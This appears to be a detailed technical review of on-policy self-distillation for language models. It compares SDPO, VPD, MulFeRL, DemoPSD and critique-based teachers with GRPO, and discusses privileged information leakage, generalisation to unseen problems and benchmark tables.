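In the "Don't include n" example, the policy wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. Python's range stops just before its second number, so this includes n, while `range(1, n)` leaves it out. The two versions first differ right after the letter n. Suppose the feedback lowers the policy's probability for the plus sign there from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises its probability for the closing bracket from 0.05 to 0.5. The plus sign then gets an advantage of log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, and the bracket gets log(0.5/0.05) = +2.30. Training makes the bracket more likely even though the policy didn't write it there. GRPO could do that only after sampling an answer with the bracket in that position.

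The remaining probability is 0.35 without the feedback and 0.40 with it. Counting all the other tokens as one, the loss at this position is

0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.5) + 0.35 × log(0.35/0.40) = 0.91

SDPO uses the same shortcut to save memory, comparing only the student's most likely tokens one by one. The loss is close to zero where the feedback makes no difference, as in the name of the function.

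Re-scoring an existing answer is much faster than generating a new one, so an SDPO step takes only slightly longer than a GRPO step. But the teacher has to score text it might never have written, as *sd problems*, a blog post on self-distillation, explains. Once the plus sign is there, a 1 is the obvious next token with or without the feedback, so its advantage is near zero. Errors that follow from an earlier one can go uncorrected, as the wrong answer to the ice-cube puzzle did. Hübotter and colleagues tried an update that accounts for each token's effect on later text, but found no measurable gain.

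In the coding experiments, the feedback can include the output of a failed test, such as an error message and the input that caused it. It can also include a correct program that the policy wrote in another attempt at the same problem. On tasks that only mark answers right or wrong, SDPO uses only correct answers from the policy's other attempts as feedback.

### Why the teacher has to change slowly

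The teacher and student share their weights, so each update to the student also changes the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues compared this teacher with three that are more stable. The table shows each student's best accuracy within 90 training steps on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems.

| Teacher | Student's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The current policy | 36.1% |
| The initial policy, frozen | 48.8% |
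| A moving average of the policy's weights | 49.3% |
| A mixture of the initial and current policies' predictions | 50.6% |

Training eventually diverged when the current policy served as the teacher. The moving-average teacher shifts its weights only 1% of the way toward the student's at each step, so after 80 steps the original weights still make up 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, of the teacher. The mixture, which the researchers call a trust-region teacher, averages the log probabilities of the initial and current policies, with a weight of 0.99 on the initial policy.

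Most of SDPO's gain evidently doesn't depend on the teacher getting better, since the frozen teacher came within two points of the best one. Hübotter and colleagues take the last two results as evidence that an improving teacher helps, but with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.9 points, that gap could be noise.

### What SDPO gained, and from which feedback

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, with its long thinking turned off, on LiveCodeBench v6. The last column averages four scores on unrelated tasks to show how much the model forgot.

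| Training | LiveCodeBench v6 | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4 |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4 |

SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's answers, which is close to the ILF recipe, did worse than SDPO, even though the teacher had the same feedback and had to generate its own answers. SDPO also forgot the least, but it scored only 0.6 points higher than GRPO on the other tasks. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of training on a succession of tasks, found however that SDPO forgot much more than GRPO.

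To separate the sources of the gain, Hübotter and colleagues varied the information given to the teacher. They measured how often the teacher itself solved the problems before training and how well the student did after 60 steps.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the policy | 42.4% | 42.6% |
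| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the attempt it is scoring | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The error output is the only part that resembles a critique. With it alone, the student ended slightly below what GRPO reached in 80 steps. The policy's own solutions alone worked a little better, although the policy could already write these itself. Using both added 5.7 points for the student but barely changed the teacher's initial accuracy. The error output probably helps most on problems the policy has not yet solved, because there is no solution to show.

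Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt made things worse. The teacher's own program produced the same test output as the failed attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the prompt left the attempt out. The student's predictions also became less varied.

Another comparison tested how much the detail in the advantages mattered. Averaging them into a single number per answer, the form GRPO uses, still gave better results than GRPO, so the feedback helped even without credit for individual tokens. Scoring each position separately did better, and scoring the alternative tokens at each position did best.

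The method also depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. Among Qwen3 models, SDPO's lead over GRPO was slight for the smallest and grew with model size. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates worked better than SDPO alone for Qwen3-0.6B, but slightly worse for the 8B model.

On science questions and tool use, where the teacher saw only the policy's correct attempts, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's. Shorter reasoning can hurt models that rely on long traces. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), distilling from a teacher with privileged context lowered such models' accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms.

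### Training on a single hard problem

Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO to search for a solution to one problem at a time. They chose 19 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and updated the model after every 16 attempts. GRPO would be useless until the first success, since every attempt in each group would be wrong.

On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5%, and a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt succeeded in 35.6%. At the start, the self-teacher failed every try at 15 of the 19 problems. It could evidently still identify some faults in the student's programs, much as teachers in on-policy distillation could give useful grades on problems they had failed to solve.

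The abstract's claim that SDPO needed a third as many attempts refers to the point at which each method had a 22% chance of success on the nine hardest problems. On average across those nine problems, SDPO needed 1,739 attempts and repeated sampling needed 2,180, counting each failed run as 2,750 attempts. Of all 19 problems, SDPO was slower than repeated sampling on eight.

### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

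The main experiment trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems, so it can't show whether the model got better at programming or learned the answers to these problems. This is a serious limitation, though it wouldn't matter if the aim were to solve one particular problem. Training used a random half of each problem's test cases, and the final evaluation used all of them. Hübotter and colleagues describe this split and compare it with contest websites, which show programmers some tests and keep others private.

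In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues split the problems in half and trained on only one half. They otherwise followed the original setup, with three models, four runs of each method and 200 training steps instead of about 80. The table shows the change in accuracy on the unseen half, in percentage points.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
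| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO was already 2.5 to 7.5 points behind GRPO on the unseen problems after 80 steps, so longer training was not the only cause. Half of the benchmark is only about 65 problems, so the final gap for each Qwen model is roughly four problems. But SDPO trailed GRPO for all three models, and the gap for Olmo was much larger.

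On the training problems, the researchers reproduced the original result, with SDPO ahead of GRPO on every model after 80 steps. GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps, but SDPO stayed ahead on Olmo. Most of SDPO's gains carried over to test cases held back from training. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 23.1 points on the test cases used in training and by 18.4 on the others, so the model had learned programs that solved those problems, not just how to pass particular tests. After SDPO, it wrote fewer distinct programs for each problem than after GRPO, which Adhinarta and colleagues regard as a sign of memorisation.

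The original experiments on science and tool use had already tested models on questions not used in training. On these new questions, average accuracy across five subjects rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and to 67.0% with GRPO. SDPO did better in chemistry, and GRPO did better in tool use.

The methods differed more on subjects the model had not trained on. Training with SDPO on one of the four sciences lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it slightly. In the worst case, SDPO training on physics cut tool-use accuracy from 57.9% to 12.5%, although that figure varied widely between runs. These losses are hard to reconcile with the mild forgetting in the original coding experiment. The pattern reversed when the model trained on tool use, where SDPO raised average accuracy on the other subjects by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

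### Comparing the updates with the policy gradient

Adhinarta and colleagues also examined the direction of SDPO's updates. Supporters of self-distillation had argued that a model with privileged context approximates an ideal teacher of this form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β controls how far the teacher departs from the student. Suppose the student writes one correct answer 15% of the time, another 5%, and wrong answers the other 80%. With β = 1, the ideal teacher changes these to 30%, 10% and 60%. Both correct answers become twice as likely, so the ratio between them stays the same. A self-teacher that has just read the second answer may favor it at the expense of the first.

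The researchers prove that distilling from the ideal teacher moves the weights in the same direction as the policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. They then compare each method's update on the training problems with the policy gradient on unseen problems, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A small step along the update raises the expected reward on the unseen problems if the similarity is positive and lowers it if negative.

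| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 | −0.167 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 | +0.013 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 | +0.062 |

SDPO's updates were far more consistent from run to run than GRPO's. Low noise is usually one of the method's advantages, but here the updates consistently pointed in an unhelpful direction, or close to it. For Qwen3-14B, SDPO's value has an error of 0.112, so the sign of the value is uncertain.

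These measurements cover only the first step of training, and a low similarity at that step doesn't always lead to a poor result. The same paper tested On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a related method in which the teacher can reason at length and the student can't. In one version, the similarity was −0.157, yet the student's average on competition mathematics rose from 19.3% to 44.6%. The student had learned to imitate the teacher's long reasoning, which would not show up in a policy gradient computed from the student's usual short answers. The results on unseen problems are therefore better evidence against SDPO than the gradients are.

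Hübotter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026. The re-examination covers the standard forms of SDPO and OPSD, so it does not show how well later versions generalise.

### Training the teacher as well as the student

SDPO does not train the teacher to make better use of feedback. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, argue that this eventually holds the student back. As the student improves, the teacher gets less and less information from the feedback about which answers are good.

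Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), alternates between training the teacher and training the student, which still share one set of weights. The teacher's training uses how much more likely a whole answer y becomes with the feedback in view:

r(y) = β log [ π(y | x, f) / π(y | x) ]

It raises r for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones by reducing this loss:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − δ) − log σ(δ − r⁻)

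Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the values for a correct and a wrong answer, δ is the midpoint between their averages, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If β is 1 and the feedback doubles the probability of a correct answer and halves that of a wrong one, r⁺ is 0.69, r⁻ is −0.69 and the loss is 0.81. If the feedback changed neither probability, the loss would be 1.39. After each such step, the student takes five steps of ordinary SDPO distillation from the improved teacher.

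On LiveCodeBench v6, VPD scored 49.6%, compared with 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO. This experiment copied SDPO's setup, including the overlap between training and test problems, so it doesn't address the October criticism. On science questions, VPD raised Qwen3-8B's average to 77.2%, while SDPO reached 74.4% and GRPO 73.1%. When the feedback was the model's own critique of its failed answers, VPD scored 78.1% and SDPO 74.9%. The extra training increased the running time by 30% to 55%.

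SDPO collapsed on hard mathematics and when training started from a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. Training the teacher, as VPD does, only delayed the collapse, and GRPO did best in both cases. The VPD team suspects that a base model can't interpret the feedback, and that in mathematics even slightly wrong guidance at each token can reinforce faulty steps.

### MulFeRL and the comparison with SDPO

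*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to having the policy write new answers, but only when every attempt in a group has failed. GPT-4o reads the failed attempts and writes a short comment on what went wrong and how to fix it, without giving the answer. The policy then writes eight new answers with this comment placed inside its reasoning. There are at most two such rounds.

If only some of the eight new answers are right, MulFeRL applies GRPO to them. If all eight are right, GRPO has nothing to compare, so MulFeRL contrasts them with the failed answers from the previous round. If all eight are wrong after the last round, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

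The researchers trained two models on 4,000 mathematics problems. They then tested them, without outside feedback, on eight other question sets, five in mathematics and three in science and general reasoning. Every method that used feedback got it from GPT-4o.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.16 | 50.34 |
| GRPO | 39.58 | 61.24 |
| SDPO | 38.83 | 61.51 |
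| RLTF-FM | 39.13 | 62.78 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.83 | 63.65 |
| MulFeRL | 46.26 | 68.36 |

SDPO had the same number of first attempts and training steps as MulFeRL and used the same source of comments. But MulFeRL could generate up to 16 more answers to a problem and receive another comment, so the total budgets were not equal. This version of SDPO showed the teacher the attempt it was scoring and left out the policy's own correct solutions. Both choices had lowered SDPO's accuracy in the original coding experiments, so a better-tuned version might have narrowed the gap.

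The quality of the comments mattered for both methods. When the original Qwen3-4B rather than GPT-4o wrote them, SDPO's score fell to 60.06, slightly below GRPO's, and MulFeRL's fell to 65.62.

These results also complicate the case against SDPO, because it improved both models about as much as GRPO did even though the test questions were new. Its teacher received comments on mistakes, whereas in the October experiments it received test output and complete solutions. That may be why its gains carried over to new questions this time, but the tasks, the training data and most of the models were different too.

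## Showing the teacher a solution or a critique

In mathematics, researchers who use self-distillation usually show the self-teacher a complete reference solution. This makes the teacher much better at solving the problem but also changes how it reasons. A student that copies this reasoning can get worse at problems that come without a solution.

### A teacher that has no need to search

Suppose a problem asks for two whole numbers that add up to 31 and multiply to 228. A student without the solution might try 10 and 21, which give 210, then 11 and 20, which give 220, and then 12 and 19, which work. A teacher that has read the solution can go straight to 12 and 19 and check their sum and product.

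In on-policy self-distillation the teacher only grades the student's answer, but its grades reflect the same shortcut. Suppose the student has just rejected 10 and gives 11 a probability of 0.5 and 12 a probability of 0.1 as the next number to try, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.95. The advantage is log(0.02/0.5), or −3.22, for 11 and log(0.95/0.1), or +2.25, for 12. Training therefore discourages trying 11, the next step of the search, and encourages jumping to 12, the right number. If the next problem has a sum of 37 and a product of 322, the student has no basis for jumping to 14, but it has learned to name a pair early and spend less time testing pairs.

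*One Symptom, Three Levers* describes these advantages as pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely a token becomes once the teacher is given the solution. The value is high for text that the solution implies and low for words such as "wait" and "maybe", which an informed teacher rarely needs. The review also borrows a test from robotics, where privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the inputs it will have when deployed. In one driving experiment, an agent with a camera successfully learned from an agent that had the exact layout of the scene, because the camera image also revealed the layout. A student can also work out the number 12 from the problem, but the teacher rewards it for writing 12 before it has done so.

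### Losing expressions of uncertainty

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing a solution changes a model's reasoning. They gave a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 a set of 100 problems that it sometimes solved, and counted how many times it used ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

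| What the model saw | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The rate of doubt words fell from 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5, so the shorter answers alone don't explain why there were fewer of them.

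The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written without help. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. When they instead used 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view, accuracy fell to 20.2%. On the much easier MATH500, it fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. Correct answers can therefore be harmful training data if the model could write them only with help. But the answers written with the solution in view were about a sixth as long as the others, so the model may have learned to leave out useful working as well as expressions of doubt.

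SDPO had a similar effect when its teacher saw full solutions. It lowered the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the traces from the solutions made the drop smaller, but accuracy was still lower than before training.

To test whether losing these words contributed to the drop in accuracy under SDPO, Kim and colleagues penalised all ten of them during GRPO, even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is evidence that suppressing doubt reduces accuracy, but a penalty on "check" probably also discourages the checking that would follow it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing the words from the effect of losing the reasoning they introduce.

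SDPO had also shortened answers in chemistry, but accuracy rose there. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry set has only six main types of question, which appear in both training and testing. In mathematics, they trained on about 14,000 varied problems and tested on problems from other competitions. They also trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO learned them quickly and made answers as much as eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. SDPO hurt performance on unseen problems most when the training set was small. A model can answer familiar kinds of question without expressing doubt, which may help explain why Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO's gains in programming didn't carry over to new problems.

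The type of model also matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* found that the same privileged context harmed models that write long traces but helped ordinary instruction-trained ones. Full demonstrations worked best when answers had to be short, but the effect reversed as the length limit increased.

### Attempts to limit the leakage

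Researchers call this problem privileged information leakage. The student learns shortcuts that depend on an answer it won't have. One remedy, RLSD, uses the reward to determine whether an answer's tokens become more or less likely, and uses the teacher only to determine by how much. SRPO trains on each answer with either GRPO or SDPO, depending on whether the answer is correct. AR-OPD takes part of its signal from a teacher that is given only the first half of a trace, without the answer.

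Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, moved the training target back towards the student wherever the two sets of predictions differ:

target ∝ teacher^(1 − α) × student^α

The value of α rises with the disagreement, to a maximum of 0.15. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.1. With α at its maximum, the target probability for the first token is 0.82 instead of 0.9. The change is small even with this much disagreement, and α averaged only 0.03 to 0.06 in the experiments.

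Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four sciences. DemoPSD averaged 65.1% on new questions of the same kind, compared with 63.4% for SDPO and 60.5% for GRPO. The difference was larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the models had not trained on. During training in chemistry, SDPO's accuracy on GPQA fell from 40.5% to 28.6%, while DemoPSD finished at 41.8%. They tuned how quickly α rises for each subject, and the gain in biology disappeared with another setting.

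The DemoPSD paper also proves that the method reduces leakage, but it defines leakage as how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. A useful teacher should also disagree with the student where the student makes a mistake, and DemoPSD weakens those corrections along with the shortcuts. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the teacher and student disagree.

### Whether the teacher reacts to mistakes

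Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this directly. They collected wrong answers to Knights and Knaves puzzles and to mathematics problems at two difficulty levels. A model marked the sentences where the reasoning went wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 then judged each mark separately, and the researchers kept a mark only if both judges agreed with it. For the Olmo models' answers, Claude Sonnet 5 had also made the marks, so only GPT-5.2 was an independent judge. To test how lenient the judges were, the researchers swapped a quarter of the marked sentences for others from similar positions.

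The self-teacher then scored each answer with and without some privileged context b. The researchers took two measurements at each token. The first was a KL divergence:

KLₜ(b) = KL( π(· | x, b, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

This is large when the context changes the teacher's predictions. The second, Δ, was the advantage SDPO would give the student's own token. It is negative when the context makes that token less likely.

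Any long text in the prompt could shift the predictions, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a placebo. The placebo was the solution to a different problem when they tested a reference solution, and a critique of an answer to a different problem when they tested a critique.

They compared the 20 tokens after the first marked error with similar passages after correct sentences earlier in the same answer:

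Z = (average after the error − average in correct passages) / standard deviation in correct passages

If Δ averages −0.02 in the correct passages, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and −0.08 after the error, then Z is −0.6. Finally, the researchers subtracted the score from treating a randomly chosen correct sentence as the error. A good teacher should have a positive localization score, calculated from the logarithm of the first measurement, and a negative correction score, calculated from the second.

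| Model and what it saw | Puzzles: localization | Puzzles: correction | Harder mathematics: localization | Harder mathematics: correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, its own critique | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think, reference solution | +0.09 | −0.41 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
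| Olmo-3-32B-Think, critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.76 | −0.43 | +1.20 | −0.62 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think, its own critique | +0.47 | −0.01 | +0.40 | −0.42 |

The reference solution hardly changed how Qwen3-1.7B reacted to its mistakes, and on the harder mathematics it made the mistaken text slightly more likely. The one exception was on the puzzles, where the solution lowered the probability of the 32B model's mistaken text about as much as GPT-5.2's critique did.

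These scores are averages over hundreds of answers, and the scores for individual answers varied widely. With GPT-5.2's critiques of the puzzle answers, Qwen3-1.7B's localization score had the right sign 68% of the time and its correction score only 56%.

The researchers repeated the test on answers in which people had marked the first mistake. The critiques again produced strong localization scores for both models tested. They clearly lowered the probability of the mistaken text for one model, but for the other the drop was clear only when the researchers left out the words that the critique had quoted.

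### Why scoring may not find the error

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake requires a search, because the model has to compare the solution with a long answer, which may use a different method, until it finds where the answer first goes wrong. A teacher that only scores has to predict each next token immediately, without writing anything to help it compare the two. A critic can work through the comparison in writing, and the teacher can then use the result. They call this method critique-conditioned self-distillation.

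Every critic saw the same reference solution as the teacher, so GPT-5.2 didn't succeed by having more information about the problem. But it is a much stronger model, so its results alone can't show that writing made the difference. Its critiques quoted a sentence within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of cases, depending on the task, while Qwen3-1.7B did so for only 18% to 21% of its own answers. These answers were about 500 sentences long and a critic could quote up to five passages, so five random quotes would land that close to any one sentence about 10% of the time. The 32B model's critiques of its own work are better evidence, since they raised its localization score on the puzzles from 0.09 to 0.47.

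Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, also found that smaller models struggle to recognize errors even when they can write, though writing may still be necessary to find them. They gave three Qwen3 models, of 1.7B to 8B parameters, partial answers and asked whether the reasoning was correct so far. The models had the reference solution and could think at length, but they identified only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. This task was harder in one respect, because Maniparambil and colleagues had told their critics that the final answer was wrong.

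When the explanations were removed from GPT-5.2's critiques of the puzzles, leaving only the quotations, Qwen3-1.7B's localization score stayed almost the same, at 0.71, but its correction score shrank from −0.62 to −0.16. With only the explanations, the localization score was 0.48 and the correction score was −0.47. The quotations mainly helped the teacher react in the right place, and the explanations mainly made it less likely to repeat the mistake.

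The critiques also restored some of the teacher's tendency to reconsider, which full solutions suppress. When the teacher was shown a critique, a word such as "wait" or "but" became its top prediction at 23.9% of the positions examined after puzzle errors, compared with 7.7% after correct sentences. When it was shown a reference solution, the figure was 4.9% after both errors and correct sentences.

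### How far the training results go

Most of this work measured a teacher without training a student. In one small training experiment, Olmo-3-7B-Think practised on four puzzles that it had failed 64 times each. GRPO eventually solved one of them. The critique method, with the model as its own critic, solved two of the three that GRPO never solved. Each method had a single run of 30 training steps.

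A larger experiment trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles for 100 steps and tested it on 300 puzzles with more characters. With GRPO alone, the model scored 50.9%. Adding critiques by GPT-5-mini raised this to 56.4%, while instead adding a teacher that was given the reference solution raised it to 56.7%. With both additions, the model scored 60.6%, or 59.3% when it wrote its own critiques.

The reference solution was therefore about as useful in training as the critiques, even though it had almost no measurable effect at the errors. Either it teaches something that these measurements do not capture, or a teacher's reaction just after the first mistake poorly predicts what a student will learn. This experiment used critiques only in groups with at least one correct answer, so only the four-puzzle experiment tested groups with none. When the model wrote the critiques itself, this took only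 6% of the training time.

### Solutions, critiques and shorter hints

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems with three kinds of signal. Students averaged 19.7% with GRPO's rewards, 30.6% with a teacher that saw the reference solution, and 35.8% with a teacher that saw a step-by-step critique. QwQ, a 32B model, wrote the critiques. It copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote the first wrong one in the student's style.

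The critique copied the correct steps so that the teacher would not mark them down. When shown a reference solution, the teacher marked down even correct steps because the solution usually differed from the student's answer in wording and notation. It also did this when the critique merely said that a step was correct. If the critique repeated the wrong step, the teacher tended to copy it despite the correction that followed. Hübotter and colleagues may have run into the same problem when they showed SDPO's teacher the failed attempt. Kara and Ersoy illustrate these effects with individual answers, so it is unclear how common they are.

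The accuracy gap is also uncertain. The critique led by 5.3 points on a test of 30 problems, which is equivalent to fewer than two problems. For each measure, Kara and Ersoy also reported the best result from any point in training, and they used the test problems to choose it.

A hint can be much less detailed than a critique or a solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a large model write three kinds of hint for 29,434 problems. The first named a method, the second described how to look at the problem without choosing a method, and the third gave only the area of mathematics and the type of object involved. The hints averaged 39, 25 and 18 tokens respectively, compared with 657 for a full solution. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, using the best result reached on each during training.

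| What the teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Name of a method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| A way of looking at the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Type of problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The differences between contexts are mostly small. Tian and colleagues repeated the training twice more with the full solution and the two vaguest hints. Averaged over training, both hints beat the full solution in all three runs for the 4B and 8B models, by 0.5 to 1.0 points on average. For the 1.7B model, the full solution was slightly ahead. Kara and Ersoy found that a critique beat the solution for a model of that size, so a small model may need detailed help that also follows its own working.

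For the two larger models, showing the teacher only the final answer worked about as well as showing it the full solution. This doesn't fit the ranking in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, where the final answer alone is the riskiest thing to show a teacher.

Qiu and Agarwal offer an explanation for the surprising finding that an 18-token label could teach as much as a full solution. Qwen3 models can answer with or without first writing a long trace. The largest gains in their experiments came when this thinking mode was on for the teacher and off for the student. In that setup, a teacher that saw only the problem was often better than one that also saw the solution. After 100 updates, students of the problem-only teacher were ahead by 15.2 points for the 4B model and 8.6 for the 8B model when they answered without a trace. These students seem to have been learning to reason without a trace more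 like they already could with one.

Kara and Ersoy used the same combination of modes, as did Tian and colleagues. Much of the improvement they found over the starting model may therefore have come from the teacher's thinking mode. The thinking mode doesn't explain the differences between solutions, critiques and hints, since it was the same for all three.

Seeing solutions helped Qiu and Agarwal's teachers solve problems. On problems that the 8B model had failed twelve times, its success rate rose from 0% to 58.6% when it was shown the solution. It also recovered from 88.5% of the mistakes in unfinished answers, compared with 63% without the solution. But its token-by-token grades hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

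Showing the teacher a solution could still improve the student if the training method filtered the solution's influence. When both teacher and student used thinking mode, standard self-distillation lowered the models' accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Purified OPSD, a version that discounts signals that come only from the solution, raised it by 0.7 to 1.9 points. This gain depended on the solution, because without it the teacher and student would have been identical and the student would have had nothing to learn.

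All three studies found that information that helps a teacher solve a problem doesn't necessarily help it teach. In the hint experiments, showing the teacher the full solution changed its predictions the most at every model size, but produced the best student only at the smallest size.

### When a critique contains the answer

A critique can reveal as much to the teacher as a solution does. Kara and Ersoy instructed their critic to continue from the corrected step to the final answer, so the teacher saw a complete solution in the student's notation. Their result therefore supports feedback that follows the student's working, but it isn't evidence that a critique should withhold the answer.

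Maniparambil and colleagues limited critiques to 120 words, but some critiques also gave away the answer. One problem asked for the residue of sin(1/z), which is a particular coefficient in the function's series expansion. The student answered 0. GPT-5.2 correctly objected that the series does contain the relevant term, and added that the residue is 1. In a logic puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B's critique of its own answer approved the faulty reasoning and then copied the reference answer, so it gave the teacher the answer without identifying the mistake.

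Hints can reveal the answer even when the writer is told to leave it out. Tian and colleagues gave their hint writer this instruction, but in a check of 1,200 problems, 1.4% of the hints that named a method still contained an equivalent of the answer. The rate was 4.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote the hints.

The training method can also limit what the student learns from a critique. In the 320-puzzle experiment, Maniparambil and colleagues used the critique only on the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it, and only to make the student's own words less likely. On the residue problem, this method would make the student less likely to claim that the series lacks the term, but it wouldn't directly train the student to write 1.

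## One stronger model, used as critic or as demonstrator

Song and colleagues' work on RL from Text Feedback did not compare critiques with solutions from the same strong model. A fair comparison must hold the stronger model and the tasks fixed and vary only whether the model writes critiques or solutions. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this.

### Coding runs from the same 67 tasks

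In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the two roles on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. The student was Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger model was Qwen3.8-27B. For one set of training data, the student did the tasks while the stronger model reviewed its progress and sometimes inserted a comment. For the other, the stronger model did the tasks itself. The researchers kept only successful runs and fine-tuned a separate copy of the student on each set.

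The training tasks came from seven projects and the 108 test tasks from four others. The researchers also tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks and uses a different harness (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results). The students had no critic in either test.

| Training data | SWE-Bench Pro, new projects | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
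| None | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| The stronger model's runs | 39.5% | 7.9% |
| The student's runs with critiques | 38.9% | 25.8% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the two trained students were less than one task apart. On Terminal-Bench, the student solved an average of 21 tasks before training, 7 after imitating the stronger model, and 23 after training on critique-guided runs. Imitation made the student worse even though the stronger model was good at these tasks, solving 65.9% of Terminal-Bench in another of the paper's experiments. Both sets of training runs used the same harness, so the change of harness can't by itself explain why only one student got worse.

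### How the critic's comments entered the data

The critic reviewed the run every few turns, and whenever the student repeated itself, hit errors or reported that it had finished. It saw only the student's record of the run and could not execute anything. In one example from the paper, a coding agent searched a project eight times with an option that its search tool didn't support. It had also hidden the error messages, so every search came back empty. The critic pointed this out and supplied a working command. The agent ran it unchanged, found the right file and completed the task, which it had failed in all three attempts without a critic.

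Before a comment reached the agent, a second call to the critic model checked whether the evidence supported the comment and whether the correction was necessary. A filter also removed comments that mentioned hidden tests, which kept out some information that the student could not have had. When Mei and colleagues ran the critic on Terminal-Bench without these checks, most of its benefit disappeared. They did not test how the checks affected the training data, where selecting successful runs would already have removed many of the worst effects of bad comments.

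The student would have no critic after training, so the researchers deleted the critic's comments from the training examples. That alone would sometimes have made the student appear to change course for no reason. On the 4.9% of turns that followed a new comment, the researchers therefore rewrote the critic's diagnosis as the student's own thought and trained the student to produce it.

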